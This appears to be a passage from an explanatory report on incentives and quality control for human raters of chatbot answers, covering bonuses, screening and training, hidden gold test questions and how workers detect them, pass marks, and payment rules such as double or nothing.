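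### Tasks on which trying harder helps

Money can improve a rater's answers only on tasks where trying harder leads to better answers. Ho and colleagues call these tasks effort-responsive. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 after reviewing 74 laboratory studies. They found that pay for performance helped with memory and clerical tasks, for instance, where extra effort improves results.

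Ho and colleagues added two transcription jobs to see whether the same was true online. They also checked whether, in all four tasks, workers on flat pay who spent longer did better.

| Task | Quality gained per extra minute, on flat pay | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 0.42 typos | 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pictures | 0.17 correct pairs | more correct pairs than any other group |
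| Copying out handwriting | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Transcribing accented speech | no significant gain | no significant gain |

Bonuses did not clearly improve accuracy in either transcription job, but for different reasons. The 220 workers who transcribed handwriting had little room to improve, since those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. On the harder of the two images, the bonus raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%, which may have been due to chance (p = 0.055). The 400 workers who transcribed speech had more room to improve, with only 75.4% of words right, but a $1 bonus did not make them more accurate, since replaying a recording doesn't necessarily help a listener make out a word in a heavy accent.

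Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot. The requester gives the task to a small number of workers at a flat rate, measures the quality of their work, and plots it against the time each worker took. If the slower workers did clearly better, a bonus may help. The requester then decides whether the improvement is worth the cost of the bonus.

Rating chatbot answers includes some tasks where extra effort improves accuracy and others where it makes little difference. Checking whether an answer misstates a date or leaves out half of the user's request resembles proofreading, because a second reading can reveal something the first one missed. When two good answers differ mainly in tone, the choice is close, and another five minutes may not change a careful rater's mind. Paying for accuracy on such items mostly rewards luck. How much effort improves accuracy also depends on the tools available.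 Anyone repeating the proofreading experiment today would have to stop workers from pasting the article into a chatbot, which could find the typos with almost no effort from the worker.

The experiments by Ho and by Mason and Watts also differed in how much work was available. Mason and Watts let workers continue to the next task, so taking more care with one task left them less time to earn from others. Ho allowed each worker to do the job once, so a proofreader who spent another three minutes gave up only what she could have earned elsewhere. Ho and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, that workers in the earlier studies either found the tasks easy or had been told in the instructions what standard to expect. Both explanations are plausible, but the one about available work is more worrying for a developer whose raters have a long queue of comparisons.

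### Why time is a poor measure of effort

The pilot test uses time to measure effort, but it compares different people. Conscientious workers may be both slower and more accurate, which would make a task look effort-responsive even if slowing the others down wouldn't make them more accurate. Differences in skill could also hide a real benefit from effort, since a good typist with a good ear would finish the speech transcription early and get more words right. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause.

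A higher bonus can also make workers spend longer on a task without making them much more accurate. When Yin and colleagues raised the bonus from 4 cents to 8 between two sets of pictures, workers spent 87 seconds longer on the second set, relative to workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents, but found only 0.02 more differences.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) found the same thing with far more money at stake. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that tend to mislead people, such as questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. According to the working-paper version, the highest stakes were a hundred times the usual laboratory payment and more than a month's income. Students took 40% longer to answer, but their accuracy rose very little or not at all, which was less than experts had predicted.

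Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, gave students in Toulouse 27 puzzles from an IQ test. Students who earned €1 per correct answer, with no fee for turning up, spent longer on the test than those who received a €15 fee plus 1 cent or nothing per answer. The €1 group scored about 19 against 18, a difference that could have been chance. Students who got 1 cent per answer and no fee were also slow, so the higher pay per answer may not have caused the extra time.

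If raters spend longer on a task, that is therefore only weak evidence that a bonus is improving their ratings. The requester can instead offer the bonus to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' accuracy on items with known answers. This comparison needs many raters. Ho and colleagues had about 167 workers in each group, and their gain of 1.3 typos was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). A pilot with 20 raters would probably miss an effect of that size.

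### Very small rewards

A small bonus can make work worse if it replaces another reason for doing the job well. Psychologists call this the crowding out of intrinsic motivation, which is the interest, pride or sense of duty that people bring to a task without extra pay.

The best-known evidence in economics comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. They paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels (about $17) to sit a 50-question test. The questions called for reasoning and calculation, so that a student's score would depend mainly on effort. Forty students were offered nothing more and averaged 28.4 correct answers. Another 40 could earn a tenth of a shekel (about 3 US cents) per correct answer and averaged 23.1. Students offered 1 shekel per correct answer averaged 34.7, and those offered 3 shekels averaged 34.1.

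Much of the drop came from students who barely tried. Gneezy and Rustichini counted 11 students with fewer than 16 correct answers in the group with the tiny payment, compared with six in the group without one and none in the two better-paid groups. Eight of those 11 got nothing right. Among the remaining students, the average was 30.7 with the tiny payment and 33.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even the full drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.0875).

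A second experiment, with pairs of high-school students who collected for charity from door to door, showed a similar pattern. Pairs who got no commission raised 239 shekels on average, those on 1% raised 154 and those on 10% raised 219. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that once money is involved, people treat an activity as a commercial transaction and consider whether the money is worth the effort. Managers may not expect a small payment to reduce performance. When the researchers asked 53 other students to choose an incentive for a test-taker whose score would determine their own earnings, 46 chose to pay the tenth of a shekel. On these results, they would have lost both the payment itself and the earnings from a higher score.

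Later experiments didn't find the same drop. In Toulouse, students offered 1 cent per answer on top of their fee scored 18.2, against 18.0 for those offered only the fee. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) ran a much larger test, in which 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes for a flat fee of $1. One group could also earn a tenth of a cent for every 100 points, which came to around 2 cents in total. They scored 24% higher than workers whose score didn't affect their pay. A rate ten times higher raised output by 33%, and a rate a hundred times higher added only another 7%. The 208 academic experts who gave forecasts had expected the tiny payment to reduce effort by 12% on average.

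Pressing keys is dull and requires no judgement, so there may have been little motivation to crowd out. The puzzles in Toulouse were interesting enough that students may have tried hard whatever they earned. Rating falls somewhere in between, but contract raters already work for money, and in Gneezy and Rustichini's account the damage comes when payment is first introduced. If an employer offers paid raters a very small bonus, it is therefore more likely to bring no improvement, as with Ho's proofreaders, than to make their work worse. Small payments are riskier for a site like Arena, whose users vote for free.

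### Screening and training compared with pay

Scores can vary as much among people on the same pay as between groups on different pay. A reanalysis of the Haifa experiment by Ondřej Rydval and Andreas Ortmann, quoted in Decision Science News, found that the typical students in any two pay groups differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within the 1-shekel group, a student a quarter of the way from the top also beat one a quarter of the way from the bottom by 13, and the gap between the best and worst students was much larger. A requester might therefore gain as much from choosing raters well or teaching them as from paying them more.

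Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, tested this on 68,000 labels from Mechanical Turk. For each of 34 combinations of task and method, 40 workers labelled 50 items. In the first experiment, workers estimated how many people were in a photograph, rated how positive or negative a tweet was, or picked the odd word out of a list.

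Some workers first had to answer at least four of five questions correctly on a reading test. Others went through worked examples of the task and then had to label eight of ten practice items correctly. A third group did both. One comparison group faced only the usual reputation filter of 100 completed tasks and 95% approval, and another faced no filter. Each method was tested with and without a bonus that doubled workers' pay if they matched the most common answer among 39 other workers.

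Mitra and colleagues found that screening and training both improved workers' accuracy, whether they measured it by agreement with the crowd or with an expert. On the harder tasks, workers who had neither got 55–80% right, compared with 65–90% for the rest. The bonus helped only workers who had been neither screened nor trained, and doubling pay barely improved the accuracy of those who had been through both.

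The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from teaching, because the training also screened workers: those who failed the practice items never reached the real ones. It may have kept out careless people as well as confused ones, since someone who intends to skim has little reason to take a test first. Requesters care more about the quality of the labels than about which mechanism produced it, and screening has a practical advantage over bonuses because the requester pays for it once per rater rather than on every batch.

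A second experiment compared incentives among workers who had all passed both tests. They judged how credible tweets were, a more subjective task. Workers offered a bonus for matching the majority did so most often. Those on the Bayesian truth serum did so least often, although it had been one of the few successes in Shaw's experiment. But when Mitra and colleagues compared the answers with those of three librarians, agreement didn't differ between the schemes. The majority bonus paid workers to say what other workers would say, so their higher agreement with the majority doesn't show that they judged the tweets more carefully.

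An entry test can't ensure that raters stay careful. A rater who tries hard for ten practice items may skim the next thousand. The workers in Mitra's study labelled only 50 items per condition, too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

### Incentives in studies of people working with AI

Most of these experiments predate chatbots, and none asked people to rate a chatbot's answers. Newer research studies how people make decisions with an AI system's advice, which is closer to the work of a rater who sees an AI's verdict. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 such studies, published up to November 2023, paid the online workers who took part.

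Researchers mentioned base pay in 83 of the studies and bonuses in 52. They usually set the amounts by rule of thumb and rarely explained how they had chosen a bonus. Raters in one study earned $1 plus a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%, while those in another earned $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correct label. The proofreading results suggest that these offers could produce very different amounts of effort. Researchers did not mention incentives in eight studies, and they discussed what effect incentives might have had in only 12.

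The few studies that varied the stakes had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how far people over-relied on the AI, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to their trust in it. Kaur and colleagues point out that the tasks and conditions were too different for a direct comparison. Some researchers also didn't follow the payment rules they had announced. In one study, they told participants that at least the top half would get $2 for thorough evaluations, then paid everyone the $2. That deception didn't necessarily weaken the incentive during the task, but participants who found out would have less reason to believe the next requester's bonus offer.

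## Hidden test questions with known answers

Ho and colleagues put the typos into the article themselves, so they could count how many their proofreaders missed. A developer with 10,000 new comparisons doesn't know which answers are better, but it can determine the right answers to a few comparisons in advance, mix them in with the rest and see how each rater does on them. These are gold questions, which companies also call test questions, control questions or honeypots.

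*How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on Qure.ai's engineering blog, compares hidden test questions, or gold questions, to mystery shoppers. A shop assistant who knows that any customer might be an inspector has a reason to treat every customer well. Gold questions can likewise make a rater careful on ordinary items, but only while she can't tell which items are gold.

### Making, placing and retiring gold questions

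Requesters usually make test questions from real items. On the platform run by Appen, a data-labelling company, the requester picks items from its own dataset, marks the acceptable answers and writes a reason for them, according to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) points out that if ordinary workers supply the answer key instead of experts, several of them have to answer each question because any one may be wrong.

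Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. Where opinions can reasonably differ, the requester can accept more than one answer. For example, if a tweet could be either "slightly positive" or "highly positive", both count as right. Appen also recommends spreading the right answers evenly across the options. If the options are "harmless" and "harmful", a rater who marks everything harmless without reading it will then get only half of the test questions right, even if nearly all the other answers in the batch are harmless.

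A rater may first take a quiz made up entirely of gold questions and, if she passes, find more of them among the ordinary items in her work. The requester sets the length of the quiz, the number of gold questions on each page and the accuracy she must maintain. At Qure.ai, a batch has 27 ordinary recordings and three gold ones. An annotator can do at most two batches a day, so the company gets at most six gold answers from her on the first day. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which means ten for 100 labels and 50 for 2,500.

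Appen shows each gold question to a rater only once, so the number of gold questions limits how many items she can do while still being tested. With 100 gold questions, a ten-question quiz and one gold question in every ten items, she will run out after 900 items. The requester must then stop her, write more questions or let her continue untested.

If a rater's accuracy falls below the minimum, the platform removes her from the job and disregards all her answers, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. Raters can contest a question they think is unfair. When many raters miss or contest a question, the requester can correct its answer or switch it off. The platform then recalculates everyone's scores and readmits raters who had failed because of that question.

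This appeals process matters because even a few mistakes in the answer key do a lot of harm. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of two-option questions right, but one gold answer in 20 is wrong. Her measured accuracy drops to 90.5%, and her chance of a perfect score on ten questions falls from 60% to 37%.

### Attention checks

Survey researchers often use a simpler test called an attention check, which includes an instruction on what to click. Pei and Yue (2022) give two typical examples. One has a long introduction with an instruction to ignore the next question, about how the respondent is feeling, and tick "none of the above". The other has an instruction to click "Agree" in the question itself.

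A requester can write an attention check in a minute, and nobody can dispute the right answer. But passing it shows only that the rater read the instruction in it. She could pass every check and still choose the longer answer in every real comparison. The instruction also looks different from the ordinary items, so a rater who knows about such checks can scan for them. A gold question requires the same judgement as the items around it, so she can't pass by following an instruction.

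### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of gold questions right. Another rater takes the same care on half of the items and guesses between two options on the rest, so she gets 72.5% right. The requester tests both on ten gold questions. The careful rater has a 0.95^10 chance of a perfect score, or 60%, and the half-guesser has a 0.725^10 chance, or 4%. Allowing a few errors changes both figures:

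| Errors allowed in ten questions | Careful raters who pass | Half-guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4% |
| One | 91% | 19% |
| Two | 99% | 45% |

If a requester with 80 careful raters and 20 half-guessers demands a perfect score, about 32 careful raters and 19 half-guessers will fail, so most of the people removed were doing their job properly. The requester also loses their work, because platforms typically discard every answer from a removed worker, and other workers then have to redo those items (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018, *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*). If the requester allows two errors, only about one careful rater fails, but nine half-guessers stay and keep adding noise to the data.

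Allowing one error fails about seven careful raters and keeps four half-guessers. Of the three pass marks, it has the widest gap between the two groups' pass rates, 72 percentage points, so it requires the smallest bonus to make care worthwhile. A requester that would struggle to replace its raters, such as one hiring lawyers, may still prefer to allow two errors.

A longer test fails fewer careful raters and passes fewer half-guessers. With 20 questions and three errors allowed, 98% of careful raters and 16% of half-guessers pass. With 50 questions and seven errors allowed, over 99% and about 2% pass. But if one item in ten is a test question, a rater has to do 500 items to answer 50 of them, and the requester may already have used her work by then.

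Repeating a short test has a similar effect. If the requester tests raters on ten questions every week and allows two errors, only 4% of half-guessers will pass four weeks in a row. But over a year, about 45% of careful raters will fail at least once through bad luck, so a single failure is poor grounds for dismissal.

These figures assume that raters don't adjust to the test. In slides for a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) objected that a pass mark gives good workers no reason to score more than slightly above it, and that decent, useful workers who fall slightly short get fired. He proposed paying workers in proportion to the quality of their work instead.

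Liu and colleagues analyse the first problem mathematically in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If a rater's level of care were fixed above the pass mark, her chance of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the test got longer. But a longer test also makes it safer for her to relax until she is only just above the mark. The requester can set the mark and the bonus so that she still takes as much care as it wants. Her chance of failing by bad luck then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Ten times as many questions reduce it by a factor of about four.

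### Choosing the items

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for a good gold question from their model. First, its answer should be certain, which rules out close calls such as their example of two long, competent replies to a request for the history of the bed. Second, it should have the same format and source as the other items. Otherwise a rater can recognise gold questions and work carefully only on those, and her score will no longer reflect her ordinary work.

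To find such items cheaply, they use a reward model that someone has already trained. For each pair of answers, the model estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first, and they calculate

certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

An item's certainty score is 0 when the model favors no answer and close to 1 when it strongly favors one. The requester takes the items with the highest scores, a few tens to a hundred, and can ask experts to remove any bad ones. These items look like the others in the batch because they come from it.

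Liu and colleagues checked the method on six preference datasets. They looked at the tenth of items the reward model was most certain about, and in most of the datasets it agreed with the recorded choice on more than 90% of them. Some answers in the key could still be wrong, which is a good reason to keep the experts. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, so agreement there doesn't show that people found the answer clear.

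Liu and colleagues then tested the questions on 90 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each worker read nine pairs of answers to risky requests and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were tests, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 workers, the tests were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers compared how workers who passed the tests and workers who failed them did on the other seven pairs.

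| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated better workers from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts. But each worker did only seven other items, so the 4-point difference between the two gaps amounts to about a third of an item per worker. With 45 workers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

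The attention checks were also unusually confusing. Liu and colleagues put each check's instruction at the end of the user's request, where a worker might take it for part of the conversation. One of the two checks required workers to select the answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, although their task was to pick the safer answer. Some workers who failed may have read carefully and followed the main instructions. A better-written attention check might have worked as well as the gold questions.

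The experiment also provides little evidence about whether gold questions make people try harder. All the workers faced a test and could earn the same bonus, so there was no untested group to compare them with. A gap between those who pass and those who fail shows that the test can identify careful or capable workers. Measuring the test's effect on effort would require the same kind of randomised comparison as measuring the effect of a bonus.

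### How raters can spot gold questions

Requesters pay both for experts and for raters' answers to questions that add nothing to the dataset, so they keep the pool of gold questions small and show the same ones to many people. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that workers on a large batch can then collectively identify these questions and give them extra attention.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed software to detect hidden test questions, known as gold questions, automatically. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that turns every item on her screen into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each fingerprint has appeared. Ordinary items go to a small, fixed number of workers, so their counts stay low, while the counts for gold questions keep rising. Once the counts form two distinct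 groups, the plug-in highlights the likely gold questions. It doesn't supply their answers, but a worker who wants to save time can do the highlighted items carefully and click through the rest.

Their example is a job with 2,000 ordinary items, each going to three workers, and 100 gold questions. They calculate that after 50 workers take part, the system will recognise a gold question more than 99.9% of the time. That looks optimistic if each worker does only the quiz and one page. An average gold question would then have appeared five or six times, and some no more often than an ordinary item.

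In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in, spent time only on highlighted items and answered the rest at random. In the larger job, with 76,183 answers and 4.3% gold questions, workers would have saved about half their time, and their accuracy on the gold questions would have fallen by 4%. In some versions of the smaller job, they would have finished in a fifth of the time. In both jobs, their average accuracy on the gold questions would have stayed above the 70% they needed to avoid rejection, even while they guessed on most of the real work.

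If only a tenth of raters shared the items they saw in order to identify tests, they would save almost no time. Identifying tests is easier when each ordinary comparison goes to a single rater, because an item that two raters have both seen is then probably a test, and a group chat is enough to find these matches.

To test whether workers would use the plug-in to skim, Checco and colleagues gave a working version to people deciding whether clothing reviews complained about size or fit. Across three versions of the experiment, 244 workers took part. When the plug-in marked every gold question correctly, workers spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% without the plug-in to 87.3% with it, and total time didn't change significantly. When the plug-in missed a third of the gold questions and gave an uncertain result for another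 third, workers behaved much as they did without it.

Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have made the work less stressful. But the requester had supplied the plug-in and explained it in the instructions, so workers knew someone was studying how they used it. People who install a plug-in themselves to earn more per hour may behave differently.

### Defences

The simplest defence is a larger pool of gold questions, so that each one appears less often. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job, if the expert who writes them earns four times as much as the workers. They also tried always showing the gold question that had appeared least often, but this made no significant difference. Collecting more answers for each ordinary item brings the number of times it appears closer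 to that of a gold question, but this helped little in their tests, and the requester has to pay for the extra answers.

A pool of gold questions lasts longer when the same raters stay on, because every newcomer uses up ten in the entry quiz. AI developers that hire contractors for months at a time may already have this advantage over a site like Mechanical Turk.

A requester can also make new gold questions by altering items whose answers it already knows. For example, it could change a date in a good answer and expect raters to prefer the original. Software can produce many such versions, but the plug-in groups items with similar fingerprints, so changing one date may not disguise the question. The alterations have to be large enough to keep the plug-in from matching the items while leaving the correct answer certain, and someone has to check them.

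Requesters could look for raters who work much faster on ordinary items than on gold questions. This check can wrongly flag honest raters who slow down when they recognise a test, and it misses cheats who leave every item open for the same length of time.

### Showing raters the answers

Most of these defences aim to keep gold questions secret, but secrecy also prevents raters from learning from their mistakes. With visible gold, the rater submits her answer as usual and is then told that the item was a test, what the right answer was and how she scored. Appen lets requesters choose whether to show the answer to each gold question. Showing it, along with the requester's reason, teaches raters how to do the task but makes it easier for them to share answers.

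The best evidence for visible gold comes from the face-labelling experiment, in which workers drew boxes around up to 14 faces in a photograph. Hettiachchi and colleagues scored each photograph out of 100 by how closely the boxes matched the true ones, counting each missed face as zero. The baseline, without gold questions, averaged 73.7. Paying workers in proportion to the number of faces lowered the average to 69.1, and paying for the extra faces with a later bonus lowered it to 59.5, perhaps because workers didn't trust a stranger to pay. Splitting photographs between workers didn't help either. Visible gold on about one photograph in five raised the average to 75.5, and was the only method to beat the baseline.

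They then varied the timing of the gold questions. Some workers got them all at the start, some got them at regular intervals, and others got them at the first, second, third, fifth, eighth and thirteenth photographs and so on, then about once every 20. Average scores were almost identical, but quality declined over time when all the tests came at the start and held steady when they came regularly. Quality also held steady when the tests became less frequent, which took only 11 gold questions in 100 photographs instead of 20. It made no significant difference whether workers risked a warning for poor results or could earn a bonus for good ones.

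The final version raised the average to 79.3. It kept the thinning pattern and added two bonus levels, an immediate retest after a failure, and a banner showing the worker's current accuracy. Workers had to stop if they failed three tests in a row and their average was low enough. Most of the improvement came on the most crowded photographs, where workers had previously done worst.

That makes visible gold attractive for tasks where some items take far more effort than others. A rater who has just seen that she missed four faces in a crowd, and watched her score drop, knows that the requester checks whether she found them all. Visible gold could also suit raters who check long answers for errors and may be tempted to stop after finding the first one.

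Hettiachchi and colleagues changed several things at once in the final version, so we can't tell whether the banner, the bonuses or the threat of removal had the most effect. Many workers also left after a few photographs once they met the tests, which may have raised the average without making anyone more careful. And when raters can see which questions are tests, they know exactly which ones to report to a system like the one Checco and colleagues designed, so a requester has to replace the questions more often.

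### Clear answers and easy items

Gold questions must have answers that are known for certain, so they are seldom close calls, and many are easy. A rater can therefore pass the test and still skim the difficult items. Liu and colleagues' Prolific experiment couldn't detect this, because the seven ordinary items they chose also had fairly clear answers.

The two models of carelessness described earlier show how large the problem could be. Suppose a test has ten gold questions on which 99% of careful raters agree, and raters can pass with up to two errors. A rater who reads half the items and guesses on the rest will pass 51% of the time. A rater who skims every item, catching glaring faults but missing subtle ones, will pass about 94% of the time.

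With gold questions this clear, a requester can set a stricter pass mark. If it requires a perfect score, 90% of careful raters will pass, compared with 38% of those who half-read. But the test still covers only items with obvious answers, so a rater who rushes comparisons that look long or technical may answer every one correctly.

A gold question can have a definite answer that isn't obvious. For example, two replies to a tax question might be equally fluent, with one giving the wrong filing deadline in its last paragraph. Careful raters will agree on which is better, but only after reading to the end and checking the date. A requester can write gold questions like this for each type of work it wants done well, and can similarly plant errors in longer pieces of work.

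Selecting test questions by reward-model confidence may not find many that catch skimmers. A reward model trained on raters who favour long answers could be very confident in an answer only because it is longer, and a skimmer would choose the same one. An AI model can also answer any question selected this way without the rater's help.

Gold questions cannot test a rater on close calls, such as a choice between two accurate replies that differ only in tone. The requester can at most accept both answers, and then the rater passes whichever she picks.

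## Turning test results into pay

Once a requester has scored a rater on gold questions, it must decide how much to pay for each score. It can pay a bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or raise pay gradually with the score. More elaborate rules let a rater skip a question or state how sure she is. The choice of rule affects how hard raters work, how much the requester spends on people who guess, and how often a careful rater loses money through bad luck.

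### A bonus for passing, or pay that rises with the score

Suppose a requester offers up to $50 per batch for good work. With a pass-or-fail bonus, a rater who gets at least 80% of the gold questions right receives the $50 and everyone else gets nothing extra. With proportional pay, every gold question is worth the same amount, so a rater who gets 90% right earns $45.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare both rules with an ideal in which the requester can see exactly how careful a rater is and pay her a fixed sum for that care. In reality, the requester sees only her results on n checked items, so her pay depends partly on luck. They assume that raters are risk-averse, meaning they would rather have a certain $40 than an even chance of $30 or $50. Raters therefore want extra pay for bearing the risk, and this extra pay makes up most of the requester's loss compared with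 the ideal.

With a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items the requester checks. With proportional pay it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no payment rule can make it shrink faster. To halve its loss, a requester that now checks 100 items would have to check 200 under proportional pay and about 320 with a pass-or-fail bonus. These formulas give the rate at which the losses fall but not their size, so they don't prove that proportional pay is better for a test of ten questions.

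The pass-or-fail bonus does worse because, on a long test, raters can relax until they are only just above the pass mark. If a rater who usually gets 95% of gold questions right slips to 90%, her chance of passing a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight falls from about 99% to 93%, which costs her an average of $3 of the $50 bonus. On a 100-question test with a pass mark of 80, her chance falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which costs her about 4 cents on average.

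Liu and colleagues calculate that the rater will let her accuracy fall until its margin above the pass mark is proportional to √(log n / n), where n is the number of items the requester checks. That margin is small enough that she will sometimes fail, wherever the requester sets the mark, and she will want compensation for the risk. Under proportional pay, the same slip from 95% to 90% costs her $2.50 on average, however many items the requester checks.

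Frick, Iijima and Ishii reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, using a model in which workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort. A rater who can take care only on all of her items or on half of them can't relax just a little, so the requester can set the pass mark between the two levels, and a long test will distinguish them almost without error. The loss from a pass-or-fail bonus then shrinks exponentially with n, while the loss from proportional pay shrinks more slowly. Liu and colleagues consider fixed levels unnatural for rating, which seems right, since a rater can always skim one more item.

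Neither rule can make up for an uninformative check. Suppose a rater who takes care on a share η of her items passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues show that n in both formulas should then be multiplied by

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

which statisticians call the Fisher information of one check. If the check is whether she agrees with an expert, c is 0.81 on items where 95% of careful people would choose the same answer, but only 0.25 where 75% would. For a rater who takes care on 90% of items, the requester would have to check about 21 times as many of the less clear items to get the same loss from proportional pay.

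### Double or nothing

Under both rules, a lucky guess pays as much as a carefully worked-out answer, so a rater has no reason to admit that she is unsure. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) adds an "I'm not sure" button and a matching payment rule. In the paper's example, three of the questions are gold and the bonus starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each gold question the worker answers correctly, so three right answers pay 80 cents. It stays the same for each one she skips and falls to zero if she gets any wrong.

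Suppose a rater believes her answer to one question has probability p of being right, and that she would earn m on the other gold questions. If she skips the question, she keeps m. If she answers it, she gets 2m with probability p and otherwise nothing, which is worth 2pm on average. She should answer only if p is above 50%. The amount m cancels out, so the same cutoff applies to every question, however she did on the others. A requester that prefers a different cutoff T can multiply the bonus by 1/T for each right answer instead of doubling it.

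The cutoff has to be higher for a choice between two answers, because a rater will always think one of them has at least a 50% chance of being right. If each right answer doubled the bonus, she would never gain by skipping. In their only two-option task, Shah and Zhou raised the bonus by half for each right answer, so answering is worthwhile only when she is at least two-thirds sure.

They also proved that no other payment rule meets two conditions. First, a worker must expect to earn most by answering when her confidence is above the cutoff and skipping when it is below. Second, a worker must get the minimum payment if every gold question she attempted is wrong, a condition they call "no free lunch". The second condition seems lenient because, by itself, it doesn't restrict the pay of a worker with nine right answers and one wrong.

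When the minimum payment is zero, a worker who gets any gold question wrong must get nothing, even if her other answers are right. The proof starts with a test of two gold questions. Suppose she gets the first one wrong. If she skips the second, everything she attempted is wrong, so she gets zero. If her confidence is exactly at the cutoff for answering, then answering must pay the same on average as skipping, which is zero. Payments can't be negative, so she must get zero even when her second answer is right. Repeating this step extends the result to longer tests.

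This harsh rule lets the requester spend very little on guessers. Someone who guesses on three two-option questions has a one-in-eight chance of earning the 80 cents, which averages out to 10 cents. If the requester instead paid a third of the 80 cents for each right answer, a guesser would average 40 cents. With ten gold questions, a guesser averages less than a thousandth of the maximum under double or nothing, but still half of it under the other rule. A worker who skips every question keeps the starting 10 cents, and Shah and Zhou prove that withholding it would give workers who don't know the answers a reason to guess.

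Their theory treats a worker's confidence as fixed, but a rater can often raise hers by reading more closely, and the rule rewards her for doing so. If close reading would make her 95% sure of every answer, she can expect to earn about 69 cents, compared with 10 cents for skipping every question. She has to read the whole batch because she doesn't know which three questions will determine her pay.

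### Evidence for the rule, and its harshness

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and copying out number plates. Each task had three groups of 35 workers. The first group answered every question and earned a fixed amount per correct gold answer. The second had the skip button and the multiplying bonus, and the third could also mark how sure they were. Workers in the second and third groups made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar.

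Workers who skip the hard questions will make fewer errors on the rest even if they try no harder. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The skip scheme reduced the error rate in most cases, often by half or more.

The researchers changed the buttons and the payment at the same time, so either could explain the improvement. They call the experiments preliminary and expect moderate changes to the promised amounts would have made little difference, because workers had only a few minutes to understand the rule. The results are better evidence for offering a skip button than for cancelling a bonus after one mistake.

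The rule can penalize careful raters heavily. A rater who gets 95% of answers right and attempts ten gold questions has a 40% chance of losing her whole bonus. A single error in the requester's answer key would be worse, because every rater who answered that question correctly would lose the whole bonus.

Shah and Zhou's version with confidence levels softens the penalty. In the bridge task, workers who marked an answer "absolutely sure" gained 50% if it was right and lost everything if it was wrong. Those who marked it "moderately sure" gained 40% or lost half. A worker who noticed her doubts could therefore make a mistake without losing everything.

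*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) describes a scheme in which workers tick every option that might be right. Each wrong option ticked on a gold question cuts the bonus by a fixed percentage, and leaving the right option unticked on any gold question cuts it to zero. With a 20% reduction, a worker who can't decide between three labels could tick them all and keep 64% of the bonus. This would suit a rater sorting harmful requests into several categories. When a rater compares two answers, ticking both is the same as skipping, so the scheme has no advantage over the earlier rule.

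This experiment did separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of the tick boxes, because some workers had the same boxes but a fixed bonus. More than 200 workers took part in each of three tasks, and the two groups' responses differed significantly in all three. But the statistical test combined the number of options ticked with whether the right one was among them, so it doesn't show that the payment rule made workers more accurate.

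Skipping also leaves gaps in the requester's data. *Millionaire* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) replaces the skip button with a hint, such as a description of the bridge's pylons. With the paper's settings, a right answer without a hint leaves the bonus unchanged, a right answer after a hint multiplies it by about 0.62, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker should open the hint when she is less than about 69% sure.

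| Task | Questions completed with a skip button | Questions completed with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a bridge | 74% | 99% |
| Naming dog breeds | 58% | 99.9% |
| Transcribing speech | 30% | 75% |

Workers also gave more correct answers with hints than with the skip button or under ordinary pay, but the hints contained useful information and would probably have improved accuracy under any payment rule. Hints make mistakes less likely, but a worker who makes one still loses everything.

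### Paying for a stated probability

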